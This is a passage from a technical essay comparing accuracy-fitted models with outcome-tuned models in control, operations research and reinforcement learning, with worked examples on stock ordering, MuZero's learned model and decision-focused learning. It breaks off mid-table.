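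These favourable results depend on the objective. When the aim is the lowest possible variance, the model predicts that the controller will remove all the deviation it can. If the data match that prediction, the controller has done so, and no other rule could do better. Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, argued that this does not generally hold for other objectives, and analysed one that also penalises the size of the actions. An exception is a system that responds after a long enough delay. Kumar pursued the question further with Lin and Seidman in 1985.

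Suppose each step of the two-number process has a cost of $x^2 + u^2$. The best rule is about $u = -1.17x$, with an average cost of 3.81. A controller with the false model (4.04, 1.92) instead uses $u = -2x$, which is optimal under that model. With this rule, the model correctly predicts both the next value, $0.2x$, and the average cost, 5.21. Nothing in the record contradicts the model, although the average cost is 37% higher than necessary. The controller never applies the best rule because the false model predicts that it would make $x$ grow by 79% a step.

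A regulator that is still learning changes its rule from time to time, and those changes carry some information about $a$ and $b$, but they die out as the estimates settle. Campi and Kumar show that least-squares estimates become correct in every direction in which information keeps accumulating, so any remaining error lies in directions where information has stopped accumulating. Earlier work had found that, when the set of possible parameters is finite, the estimate can converge with positive probability to a false value, leaving the cost permanently higher.

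They also point out that the mistake has a predictable sign. The false model's optimal cost equals the cost that the system really incurs, and this can't be lower than the true optimum. Models that survive in this way are therefore pessimistic, or at best neutral, about what the system could achieve. Their remedy is to choose the model that minimises

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left\lVert x_s - A x_{s-1} - B u_{s-1}\right\rVert^2 + \mu_t\, J(A,B)$$

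where $A$ and $B$ are the matrix versions of $a$ and $b$, and $J(A,B)$ is the lowest average cost attainable if the model is true. The second term favours models under which good results are possible. Its weight $\mu_t$ grows without limit, but more slowly than the logarithm of time, so that it can't overwhelm the evidence. If an optimistic model is false, acting on it produces disappointing data and the first term removes it. Campi and Kumar proved that the resulting controller reaches the optimal cost, provided that the true parameters lie within a known bounded region. The proof guarantees optimal cost, which is a weaker result than a true model.

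### Self-confirming beliefs in economics

The controller with the false model is in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently.

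Suppose a baker has no production costs and sells $120 - 10p$ loaves a day at a price of $p$ euros. Her best price is €6, which brings in €360 a day. She believes that demand is $160 - 20p$, so she charges €4. Her formula predicts sales of 80 loaves at that price, which is what she sells. She takes €320 a day and has no reason to doubt the formula. Charging €5 for a day would expose the error, since she would sell 70 loaves instead of the 60 she expected, but she believes it would reduce that day's revenue to €300.

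Fudenberg and Levine's concept requires beliefs to match observations. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo relaxed this requirement in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016) for people whose models are misspecified. Each person still acts optimally given their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to fit the resulting data as well as possible among the models the person considers. This is the usual criterion for fitting a model, except that the person's own policy generates the data.

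Suppose that the baker is certain that each €1 increase in price reduces sales by 20 loaves, and estimates only the constant in the formula. She starts at the actual best price, €6, and sells 60 loaves. To fit this to her assumption, she sets the constant to 180, which makes €4.50 look like the best price. At €4.50 she sells 75 loaves, so she revises the constant to 165 and lowers the price to about €4.13. She continues in this way until she reaches €4, where the constant is 160 and her forecasts come true. Learning from her own experience has led her away from the best price.

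### What MuZero's model gets wrong

The linear examples have only two unknown numbers, and a large neural network may not behave the same way. The most direct evidence concerns MuZero, a game-playing program that uses its model only for planning. MuZero encodes the current situation as a list of numbers, called a latent state. One network predicts the reward and the next latent state for any action, and another estimates the value of a latent state and gives a *policy prior*, a probability for each possible action. A tree search then simulates many sequences of actions inside the model, using the prior to favour the more likely ones. The model is trained to match its predicted rewards, values and action choices to those from real play, but not to predict the next screen.

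*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compares the reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual reward. For an agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon approached the limit used in training, ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

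Jinke He and colleagues found larger errors for action sequences that the agents were less likely to choose. They took states from the agents' normal play, tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The pattern held in all three tasks and seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the agents' choices became less varied.

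No sensible player would choose many of those sequences, so the researchers also tested each model on policies that the same agent had used at other stages of training. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that came later. This limits learning, because a planner can't find a better policy using a model that evaluates it inaccurately. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn visibly different rewards.

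He and colleagues tested how the model's errors affect planning by giving the search equal prior probabilities for all actions, so that nothing steered it towards familiar ones. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random simulated play to isolate the model's contribution. This search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true rules of the game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the researchers restored the policy prior, planning with the learned model outperformed the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but never did so in Breakout.

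In AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which plans with the true rules, the policy prior mainly saves time. In MuZero, it apparently also limits the model errors that the search encounters. Jinke He and colleagues found smaller errors along the simulated paths in Cart Pole, early in training, when the prior guided the search. The prior keeps the search near actions that the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate. This protects performance, but it also means that the agent seldom acts on the parts of the model that are wrong.

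In the study, the free search lacked the value network as well as the prior, so its failure does not show that the complete program would fail without the prior alone. All the agents also had value-trained models, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of narrow data. A model fitted to screens might be just as poor on unfamiliar actions. The researchers suspect that it would generalise better when data are scarce, because screens supply more information than rewards do, but they did not test this.

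Later work partly agrees with this account. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, with an additional network that decoded latent states back into images. Errors generally accumulated as the model simulated further ahead, and they were larger for positions from early in training that the finished agent no longer encountered. Reconstructions of board positions stayed much more accurate during simulation than those of Atari screens. In Breakout, the reconstructed image often lacked the ball, even before any simulation, although the agent scored about 360 points. The decoding network may have failed to recover the ball from a latent state that still represented it. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects many of the model's errors, but that very large searches can make play worse.

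*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a version of MuZero also trained to predict observations was slightly more accurate but played in much the same way. According to He and colleagues, the same research found that in most domains, planning at test time added little to what the policy network could do alone. Errors in the model have little effect on the final action when the search barely changes it.

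Two studies from 2026 compare similar errors in newer systems. *VPFlow* (2026) trained one agent's model to predict value and another's to predict the next latent state. Over 16 steps of a simulated manipulation task, the value-trained model strayed further from the real latent states, yet its agent planned successfully. The test replayed the agents' own actions from successful episodes, the conditions under which He and colleagues had found MuZero's model most accurate, so it provides little evidence about other actions.

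*Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) examines five sizes of TD-MPC2, a planning agent trained on 80 control tasks. The error in predicted reward was low for all five, between 0.028 and 0.091, while a separate measure of error in the dynamics ranged from 0.28 to 2.62. Performance collapsed only in the model with the largest dynamics error. Five models are too few to show a general relationship, but a developer who monitored only reward predictions would have had little warning of the collapse.

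### Planners that expose the error

Planning can also expose errors. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes both possibilities. An agent may act in ways that never reveal an inaccurate model's errors, or it may head for the few states in which a mostly accurate model is wrong.

The second tendency comes from selecting the highest score. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model misjudges the value of each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, which on average exceeds the true value by about 2.5. So even if the model is right on average, the chosen plan is almost sure to turn out worse than predicted. The overestimate grows with the number of options, which may help explain why very large searches can harm MuZero's performance.

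If the system carries out the plan and compares the result with the prediction, it can correct optimistic errors. Refitting the model lowers its estimate for the overrated action, the planner moves on to the next overrated one, and the optimistic errors disappear one by one. Pessimistic errors are not corrected this way, because the planner avoids the actions that the model underrates. The baker's formula predicts only €240 a day at a price of €6, so she never tries that price. Campi and Kumar deliberately biased their estimator towards optimistic errors because experience can correct them.

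Eysenbach and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks. They train the model and the policy together on a single objective, which combines reward with a penalty for transitions that look unrealistic. A classifier supplies the penalty by learning to tell the model's transitions from real ones. The model that scores best on this objective is inaccurate in any process that involves chance, because it gives each sequence of events a probability proportional to its true probability multiplied by its total reward. If two outcomes are equally likely and bring rewards of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. Its average reward is then 2.5 instead of 2, but the penalty offsets the exaggeration, so the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. In simulations, the optimistic model helped the agent explore.

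A system can correct its optimism only if it can act in the real world and learn from the outcome. *WorldGym* (2025) tests a learned video model that engineers could use in place of a real robot to evaluate control policies. On one group of tasks, the model's estimate of success was close to the true rate for a policy that had supplied some of the model's training data. When the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions, the model substantially overestimated success, apparently because it tended to generate successful outcomes for movements that were not in its training data. It still ranked the noisy policies correctly, so an engineer could use it to choose among them but would overestimate how well the chosen policy would perform.

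Agents that learn only from a fixed set of records face the same difficulty. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) summarises the usual defence. Developers train several models on the same data, treat disagreement among them as a sign that their predictions are unreliable, and penalise or cut short any simulated plan that enters a region where they disagree. Like MuZero's policy prior, the penalty keeps the planner close to familiar actions. This prevents the planner from exploiting the models' errors, but the errors remain until somebody collects data where the models disagree.

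## When conditions stay the same, is it better to fit the process or tune for the outcome?

Learning from a system's own experience is difficult largely because its actions shape its data, but in many practical problems they have little effect on it. For example, a newsagent who decides each morning how many papers to stock does not change how many people want one. If she also counts the customers she turns away, she has a complete record of past demand. As long as demand follows the same pattern, she can fit and tune on the same data, so any difference in the results comes from the methods.

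Operations researchers call fitting "estimate-then-optimise" and tuning "integrated estimation and optimisation". Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, define both formally. Let $z$ be the uncertain quantity, such as demand, $w$ the decision and $c(w,z)$ the resulting cost. A family of models gives a probability distribution for $z$ for each value of a parameter $\theta$. If the model with parameter $\theta$ were true, the best decision would be

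$$w_\theta = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[c(w,z)\right]$$

Given $n$ past observations, the two methods choose

$$\hat\theta_{\text{fit}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(z_i) \qquad\qquad \hat\theta_{\text{tune}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(w_\theta, z_i)$$

The first formula is maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, and it leaves out the cost function. Tuning works out the decision each candidate parameter would lead to and adds up what that decision would have cost on every past day. Each method then makes the decision $w_\theta$ for the parameter it chose. A third method, sample average approximation, uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest past cost.

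### A stock-ordering example

Suppose that daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and that a missed sale costs 9 times as much as an unsold unit. If an unsold unit costs 1, an order of $w$ units, up to 100, has an average cost of

$$C(w) = \frac{w^2}{200} + \frac{9\,(100-w)^2}{200}$$

The best order is 90, with an average cost of 45. At that level, demand exceeds the order on one day in ten, which balances the two costs.

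But the shopkeeper uses an exponential model, in which small demands are the most common and demand has no upper limit. Its only parameter is the mean $m$. The family is misspecified because no value of $m$ produces a uniform distribution. Under the model, demand has a 10% probability of exceeding $m \ln 10$, or about $2.3m$, so the shopkeeper orders that amount.

With plenty of data, fitting gives a mean of 50, which is the true average demand. The shopkeeper then orders 115 units, more than customers could ever buy, at an average cost of about 65 and a regret of about 20. Tuning gives a false mean of 39, but multiplying it by 2.3 gives the right order of about 90 units, so the regret is zero.

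Besides getting the order right, the tuned model correctly puts the chance of demand above 90 at 10%. Its other predictions are poor. It implies that the shop will miss 3.9 sales a day on average, when the real figure is 0.5, and it predicts an average cost of 90, twice the actual cost. A shopkeeper who compared either figure with her accounts would find the error, but tuning doesn't require that comparison.

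Now suppose the two costs become equal while demand stays the same. The best order falls to 50, with an average cost of 25. If the shopkeeper keeps her model, she orders the amount it predicts demand will exceed half the time.

| Model | Order, missed sale costs 9 times as much | Regret | Order, equal costs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, mean 50 | 115 | about 20 | 35 | about 2.4 |
| Tuned, mean 39 | 90 | 0 | 27 | about 5.2 |

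The model that was perfect under the old costs is now the worse of the two. Tuning it again for equal costs would raise the mean to 72, although demand has not changed. At a cost ratio of about 3.9 to 1, tuning would happen to produce the true mean of 50. The tuned "mean" is a setting for a particular cost ratio, so it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of demand.

### When the model family contains the truth

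The example favours tuning because the exponential model is wrong. Suppose instead that demand really is exponential with a mean of 50, so the best order is 115. Fitting, tuning and ordering without a model would then all converge on that order as the record grows, but at different speeds.

Fitting multiplies the average of past demand by 2.3. After 100 days, the resulting order has a standard error of about 11.5 units. Tuning picks the order that would have cost the least on past days, which is the level that demand stayed below on 90% of them. Its standard error is 15 units. The average regret, or cost above the best possible 115, is about 1.3 with fitting and 2.3 with tuning. Tuning needs about 70% more days of data to match fitting's average regret.

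Tuning for the outcome needs more data because it uses less of the information in each observation. To decide whether to raise her order by one unit, the shopkeeper only needs to count the days when demand would have exceeded it. Days with demand of 120 and 400 count the same, as do days with demand of 5 and 80. Calculating the average uses the exact demand on every day. If demand is exponential, the average determines the whole distribution, so even quiet days carry information about busy ones. Liu makes the same point about decision-focused methods in general, that the steps from prediction to decision and from decision to cost filter out much of the information in the data.

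Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this ordering holds for a wide class of smooth problems. When the family contains the truth, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so they compare the limiting distribution of $n$ times the regret. For any threshold, the probability that this quantity exceeds it is no higher with fitting than with tuning, and no higher with tuning than without a model. This is stronger than a claim about averages because it also rules out fitting being better on average but more likely to produce very large regret. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an estimate can be. Maximum likelihood reaches that limit in large samples, and near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in the parameter.

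When no model in the family is true, the ranking of the methods reverses. With unlimited data, fitting picks the model closest to the process in terms of likelihood, while tuning picks the model whose decision costs least, so tuning does at least as well in the long run. Ordering without a model does at least as well as tuning, because it can also choose decisions that no model in the family would recommend.

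In one of their test problems, a shop sells many products. Demand for product $j$ is normal with a mean of $3j$ and a standard deviation of 1, and a missed sale costs 5 times as much as an unsold unit. The shop knows everything except the number 3, which it estimates as $\theta$. With ten products, large-sample formulas give tuning about 2.2 times the regret of fitting. Ordering without a model has about 22 times the regret of fitting, because the shop then has to estimate ten separate order levels instead of one number.

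In the misspecified version, the shop's model overstates how much demand varies for the first four products, with a standard deviation of 5 for the first, 4 for the second, and so on. Fitting still finds the correct $\theta$ of 3, but the shop orders too much of those four products. Tuning compensates by lowering $\theta$ to about 2.98. This makes the estimate wrong and removes only about 1% of the regret, because one parameter can't offset four wrong standard deviations without making the other orders worse. Tuning has an advantage when the model is misspecified, but the size of that advantage depends on whether the adjustable parameters can offset the specific error.

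The experiments confirmed the theoretical ordering in large samples and showed similar trends in smaller ones. In their basic form, the theorems require at least as many decision variables as parameters, because otherwise many parameter values could lead to the same best decision. Large neural networks usually have far more parameters than decision variables, so the theorems do not directly apply to them.

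### How wrong the model has to be

The 2023 theorem describes what happens with unlimited data, when even the smallest permanent error eventually outweighs any difference in precision. Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so applying the theorem literally leads to the strange conclusion that the shopkeeper should always tune, even if her model is wrong by one part in a billion.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, remove this jump by working out what happens with a limited amount of data. They split the regret into parts that shrink at different speeds:

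$$R_{\text{fit}} \approx \kappa_{\text{fit}} + \frac{A}{\sqrt n} + \frac{G_{\text{fit}}}{n} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{tune}} \approx \kappa_{\text{tune}} + \frac{G_{\text{tune}}}{n}$$

The constants $\kappa$ are the regrets that remain however much data the designer collects. $A$ is a random term with mean zero, and the two $G$ terms are random terms that reflect the imprecision of the estimates. $\kappa$ is never larger with tuning than with fitting.

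Tuning has no middle term because it searches for the bottom of the cost curve, where a small error in the parameter barely changes the cost. Fitting searches for the most likely model, which may lie on a slope. In the stock example with uniform demand, the fitted order is about 115, and every further unit adds 1 to the cost. After 100 days the fitted order has a standard error of 6.6 units, so its regret is about 20, give or take 6.6. The tuned order has a standard error of 3 units, but because it lies near the minimum, its average regret is only about 0.45. Elmachtoub and colleagues call tuning's advantage in the first two terms a "universal double benefit" because it holds for any model.

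Neither method always has the smaller last term. When the family contains the truth or comes close to it, $G_{\text{fit}}$ tends to be smaller. Fitting can then have lower regret overall, as long as the permanent gap, $\delta = \kappa_{\text{fit}} - \kappa_{\text{tune}}$, is small compared with the difference in the last terms. In the exponential version of the stock example, that difference averages about $92/n$. Suppose demand departed slightly from the exponential, so that the fitted order cost 0.5 a day more than the tuned one in the long run, but the precision of both stayed about the same. Fitting would then have the lower average regret until the shop had about 185 days of data.

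An average can hide differences in risk, so the 2025 analysis compares how likely each method is to produce regrets of different sizes. If the model is slightly wrong, fitting makes very large regrets less likely. Tuning is much more likely to bring the regret below $\kappa_{\text{fit}}$, a level that fitting approaches but does not reliably beat. For some regrets in between, neither method is better in general. Elmachtoub and colleagues regard the advantage of fitting as relatively minor and limited to restrictive conditions, which is fair for an analyst with a crude model and years of records, but not for one with a good model and three months of records. Neither analyst can observe $\delta$ directly, but both can estimate it by comparing the two methods on held-out data.

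### Choosing between fixed options

The smooth theory does not cover problems in which the best decision jumps from one option to another, such as choosing a driving route. If the objective is linear in the decision, its expected value depends only on the average of each uncertain quantity, so predicting those averages accurately is enough to find the best decision.

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that simple fitting reduces regret significantly faster than tuning as data accumulate. They call this surprising. Much of a prediction's accuracy is irrelevant to the choice, so one might expect tuning to do especially well. But a prediction error does harm only when it changes the choice, which requires two options that are nearly as good as each other, so the wrong choice is only slightly worse. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that the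 advantage of fitting depends on the model family containing the true model.

Liu's traveller with two routes can illustrate the difference in speed. Suppose the average cost of the variable route really does follow a straight line, and the traveller has to find the conditions $x$ at which the two routes cost the same. If her switching point is off by $t$, she chooses the wrong route on a share of trips proportional to $t$. Each mistake adds at most an amount proportional to $t$ to the cost of the trip, so regret grows with $t^2$. Fitting uses all $n$ records to place the line, and the error $t$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so regret shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

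Tuning compares switching points by their past costs. Two candidates a distance $t$ apart lead to different choices only on the trips that fall between them, so the other records cancel out. The true difference in average cost is proportional to $t^2$, while the random variation in the recorded difference is proportional to $\sqrt{t/n}$. The traveller can reliably tell the candidates apart only if the true difference exceeds the random variation, which requires $t$ to be more than about $n^{-1/3}$. Tuning therefore typically misses the best switching point by about $n^{-1/3}$, and its regret, which is proportional to the square of that distance, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$. With a thousand times as much data, regret falls by a factor of 100 under tuning and 1,000 under fitting.

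If the true relation is curved, the advantage can reverse, as it did in Liu's original example. Hu and colleagues reach a positive overall conclusion about ordinary predictive models, which are also quick to train and simple to interpret.

### Several predictions in one cost

Fitting can also go wrong when every prediction is exactly right. In *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2022), Cameron, Hartford and colleagues examine problems in which a cost combines several predicted quantities, such as the number of customers and the time needed to reach each. Analysts often predict the average of each quantity separately and then combine the averages.

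Suppose a delivery firm has to choose between two depots and wants to minimise total driving time. Depot A has 10 parcels at 10 minutes each on half the days, and 30 parcels at 30 minutes each on the other half, because bad weather increases both orders and traffic. Depot B always has 20 parcels at 22 minutes each. The firm correctly predicts each depot's daily average for parcels and for minutes per parcel, then multiplies the two. This gives 400 minutes a day for A and 440 for B, so it chooses A. But A takes 100 minutes on good days and 900 on bad ones, an average of 500, so the firm drives 60 minutes a day more than it would have with B, even though its predictions were correct.

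Tuning could solve this by raising the predicted travel time for A to any figure above 22 minutes. The prediction would then be false, since the average is 20, but it would make up for the missing link between orders and traffic. Somebody might well want to keep this compensated error, but it would mislead anyone who used the figure to promise a delivery time.

Cameron and colleagues prove that predicting each quantity's average separately is good enough when the quantities are combined linearly, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They also construct problems in which the quantities are multiplied and the disadvantage of separate prediction, relative to tuning, grows without limit as the number of terms increases. These results assume unlimited data and perfect predictors, so they do not depend on estimation error. Tuning can also fall short, because in some problems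 no single set of predicted values leads to the best decision.

In a simulated facility-location problem, separate prediction did increasingly worse than tuning for the outcome as the correlation between demand and travel time rose. Cameron and colleagues also found published applications in transport and logistics that multiply separate predictions, but without the raw data they could only argue that harmful correlations were plausible.

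This doesn't contradict the theorems in favour of fitting, because they concern a model of the whole distribution, including the link between orders and traffic. The delivery firm left that link out, and could avoid the loss either by modelling it or by predicting the product of orders and traffic directly. Before tuning a model that gives poor results, it is therefore worth checking whether it predicts the right quantity.

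### Likelihood and reward in learned controllers

Experiments in reinforcement learning have measured how closely accuracy and performance go together. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied PETS, an agent that trains a neural network to predict the next state and then plans with it. They trained 1,000 models for Cart Pole and 2,400 for Half Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run. For each model, they compared the likelihood it gave to recorded transitions with the reward the agent earned when it planned with that model, averaged over ten trials.

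Models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward when likelihood was measured on transitions from expert performances, though with a lot of scatter. There was no clear trend when it was measured on transitions that covered the whole range of states and actions. Much of that range consists of situations that a competent agent never meets, so accuracy there has little effect on the reward.

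The length of training also mattered. Using 50 Cart Pole models of each type, Lambert and colleagues tested the controller after every pass through the data. For the networks that predicted a probability distribution, the reward peaked and then declined, while the likelihood on held-back data was still slowly improving after 500 passes. A developer who kept the model with the best likelihood on that data, as is normal practice, would have kept one that controlled the pole less well than an earlier version.

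They also searched for a model that predicted accurately but performed poorly. They started with a Cart Pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the expert level of about 180. They then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward as far as possible while penalising any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the two models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small difference in prediction changed the action.

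This attack proves that likelihood alone doesn't guarantee good control, even on data from the agent's own behaviour. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces models with high likelihood and poor control, because the search was designed to find one and started from a single network. The experiments also don't compare fitting with tuning, because the probabilistic networks were all trained to maximise likelihood.

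As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues still fitted the model to transitions, but gave more weight to those near an expert's path. Over 100 trials per setting, the weighting improved performance when the training set was small, but made results more variable when it was large. Training only on data from very close to the path made the controller worse, because random variation in its planning took it into states the model had never seen. The method also requires the expert's path in advance, and someone who already has that path has little need to learn the task. Still, the weighting is one of the simplest ways to combine accuracy and performance in a single loss.

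### Training a predictor through its decisions

Machine-learning researchers use the term *decision-focused learning* for tuning a predictive model by the quality of the decisions it leads to. Training a neural network this way is difficult. Normally, a developer works out how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. But when the decision is a choice between fixed options, a tiny change usually leaves the choice, and therefore the loss, the same, so the developer can't tell which way to adjust the parameters.

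Suppose two routes have predicted times of 10 and 12 minutes. If the second prediction falls to 11.9, the driver still takes the first route and the loss stays the same, so the training method gets no information about which way to adjust. When the second prediction drops below 10, the choice flips and the loss jumps. Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, describe the general problem, in which the gradients are either zero or undefined and the objective is typically non-convex. A non-convex objective can have many low points, so a search may settle in a poor one.

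The usual remedy is to smooth the decision during training. Instead of sending every driver down the faster route, the smoothed version splits the traffic according to the predicted times, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how even the split is. For two routes, a standard formula gives the slower one a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d/\alpha}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in predicted time. If $d$ is 2 minutes and $\alpha$ is 1, about 12% of drivers take the slower route, and a small change in either prediction alters the split enough to guide training. But the network is then learning to make good decisions for a fleet that wastes 12% of its trips. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the split is almost exactly the real decision, and the effect of a small change is about five million times weaker.

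Capitaine and colleagues choose a smoothing level that balances these two errors. They add random perturbations to deal with the many low points, and assume that a solver can find nearly the best parameters. Under these assumptions, they prove limits on regret for data that arrive over time, which they describe as the first such guarantees for decision-focused learning. In a simulated knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a limit, their algorithms outperformed both ordinary fitting and an established decision-focused method.

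Another approach replaces the decision loss with a smoother loss that has a similar minimum. Liu lists at least six such substitutes, several of them available in the software library PyEPO. Training may still require solving the whole planning problem again for each example at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large delivery network. A fast neural approximation of the solver saves time, but its errors then enter the training objective. Tuning may also need information that nobody has, such as how long the trip would have taken on the road the driver did not choose. These difficulties help explain why minimising prediction error remains attractive in practice, even where the theory favours tuning.

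When training succeeds, tuning for the outcome can produce better plans even if the forecasts are less accurate. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (2017), Priya Donti, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter used records of electricity demand from PJM, a large American grid operator, to schedule generation for the next day. Generating too little was much more expensive than generating too much. The network trained for accuracy had the lowest prediction error, as expected, but the network trained on the cost of the schedule produced schedules that cost about 39% less than the accuracy-trained network's.

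Only part of that improvement required full decision-focused training. Donti and her colleagues also trained a network for accuracy with its errors weighted by their cost, and the decision-focused network beat this one by about 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighting the errors, which a developer could do without solving a planning problem at every step.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much scarcer. The best-known field trial took place in a maternal-health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women gradually stop listening. A call from a health worker can bring some back, but the workers have time to call only a small share. A model predicts how each woman's listening will change with and without a call, and a planner uses the predictions to decide whom to call.

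*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma et al., 2023) reports the six-week trial of about 9,000 women. The trial compared calls scheduled with a decision-focused model, calls scheduled with a model fitted for accuracy, and the programme's usual practice. Listening declined significantly less in the decision-focused group, while the group with the fitted model showed no significant benefit. According to Verma and colleagues, the decision-focused model concentrated on the women whose predictions most affected the schedule.

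This is encouraging evidence that the method works with real people, real staff and imperfect data. But a significant benefit in one group and no significant benefit in the other is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two groups. The trial also measured whether women listened to the messages, which is only a step towards better health. Finally, the women's behaviour was probably far more complicated than the model allowed, and the theorems give reason to expect tuning to do better in such settings.

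## What happens when the task or the world changes?

The theorems that compare fitting with tuning assume that future decisions will resemble those in the record. But people eventually give the system a new goal, replace part of the equipment or run it in new conditions. An error may stay masked after one of these changes but not after another.

### New goals, new dynamics and new inputs

With a *new objective*, the process stays the same but the system has to achieve a different result. This change is the most likely to expose a masked error, because the old objective determined which errors could stay hidden. It exposed the errors in the false two-number model when the target changed and in the tuned stock-ordering model when the costs changed.

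With *new dynamics*, the process itself changes, and the effect of a masked error depends on how the system adapts. Suppose wear in the two-number process reduces the effect of each correction from 0.5 to 0.4, and nobody notices. The controller with the false model (2.4, 1.0) and a controller with the old true model (1.2, 0.5) both keep applying $u = -2.4x$, so both now leave 24% of $x$ after each step, and the masked error makes no difference. It also makes no difference if an engineer learns that the effect has fallen by a fifth and lowers $b$ by a fifth in each model, because the ratio of the two numbers then rises to 3 in both models, which is correct.

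But suppose she measures the new effect directly and enters 0.4. The true model becomes (1.2, 0.4) and brings $x$ to zero. The false model becomes (2.4, 0.4), so its controller applies $u = -6x$, and the process follows

$$x' = 1.2x + 0.4(-6x) = -1.2x$$

Now $x$ changes sign and its magnitude grows by 20% at every step. A correct measurement has made a working controller unstable, because it removed one of two errors that had cancelled each other.

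The stock-ordering model behaves in much the same way when demand changes. Suppose again that a missed sale costs 9 times as much as an unsold unit, and that demand doubles, so that it is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. If the shopkeeper doubles the false mean in her tuned model from 39 to 78, she orders 180 units, which is the best order for the new demand. If demand instead becomes exponential with the same mean of 50 as before, she may see no reason to revise anything. Her tuned model still orders 90 units, which costs about 7.5 a day more than the best order of 115. The fitted model, with its true mean of 50, now orders the right amount because its assumption about the shape of demand has become correct. The tuned model's lower mean used to compensate for the error in that assumption, but now makes her order too little.

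With *new inputs*, the process and the goal stay the same, but the system receives values outside the range it has handled before. Suppose the heating controller that uses 100 watts per degree instead of 200 has a thermometer correction that can add at most 3,000 watts. The correction covers the shortfall at outdoor temperatures down to −10 °C. At −15 °C the room needs 7,000 watts, but the formula supplies 3,500 and the correction adds its maximum of 3,000, so the room settles at 17.5 °C. The formula had the same error in milder winters, when the correction hid it. An unlimited correction would have hidden it at −15 °C too, so new inputs expose an error only if they take the system beyond the range in which something compensates for it.

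These changes often arrive together, because a new goal calls for new actions, and new actions take the process into unfamiliar states. Wei and colleagues quote a bound that separates the two sources of error. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in the real process and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ is the total that the model predicts, then

$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

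Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ caps the model's average error under the policy that collected the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ caps how far the new policy departs from that one in any state. Fitting the old data better reduces the first term but not the second. The bound is too loose to use as an estimate. When $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, but with a model error of only 0.0001 the bound allows a discrepancy of 140.

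### New levels and new tasks

MuZero's model does not learn to predict the screen, which makes it well suited to experiments on how such models handle change. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) gave some MuZero agents an extra prediction task, which brings their training closer to fitting. One version had to reconstruct the screen image, another had to recognise which later frame could follow from the current one, and a third had to predict its own future latent state. For comparison, the researchers built an agent with the same network but no model.

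The first test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. The rules stayed the same, so this mainly tested how the agents handled new inputs. The second test used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted different ones with the same arm, so this tested how they handled new objectives.

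| Agent | Score on new game levels (maximum 1) | Success on new tasks after training on 10 | Success on new tasks after training on 45 |
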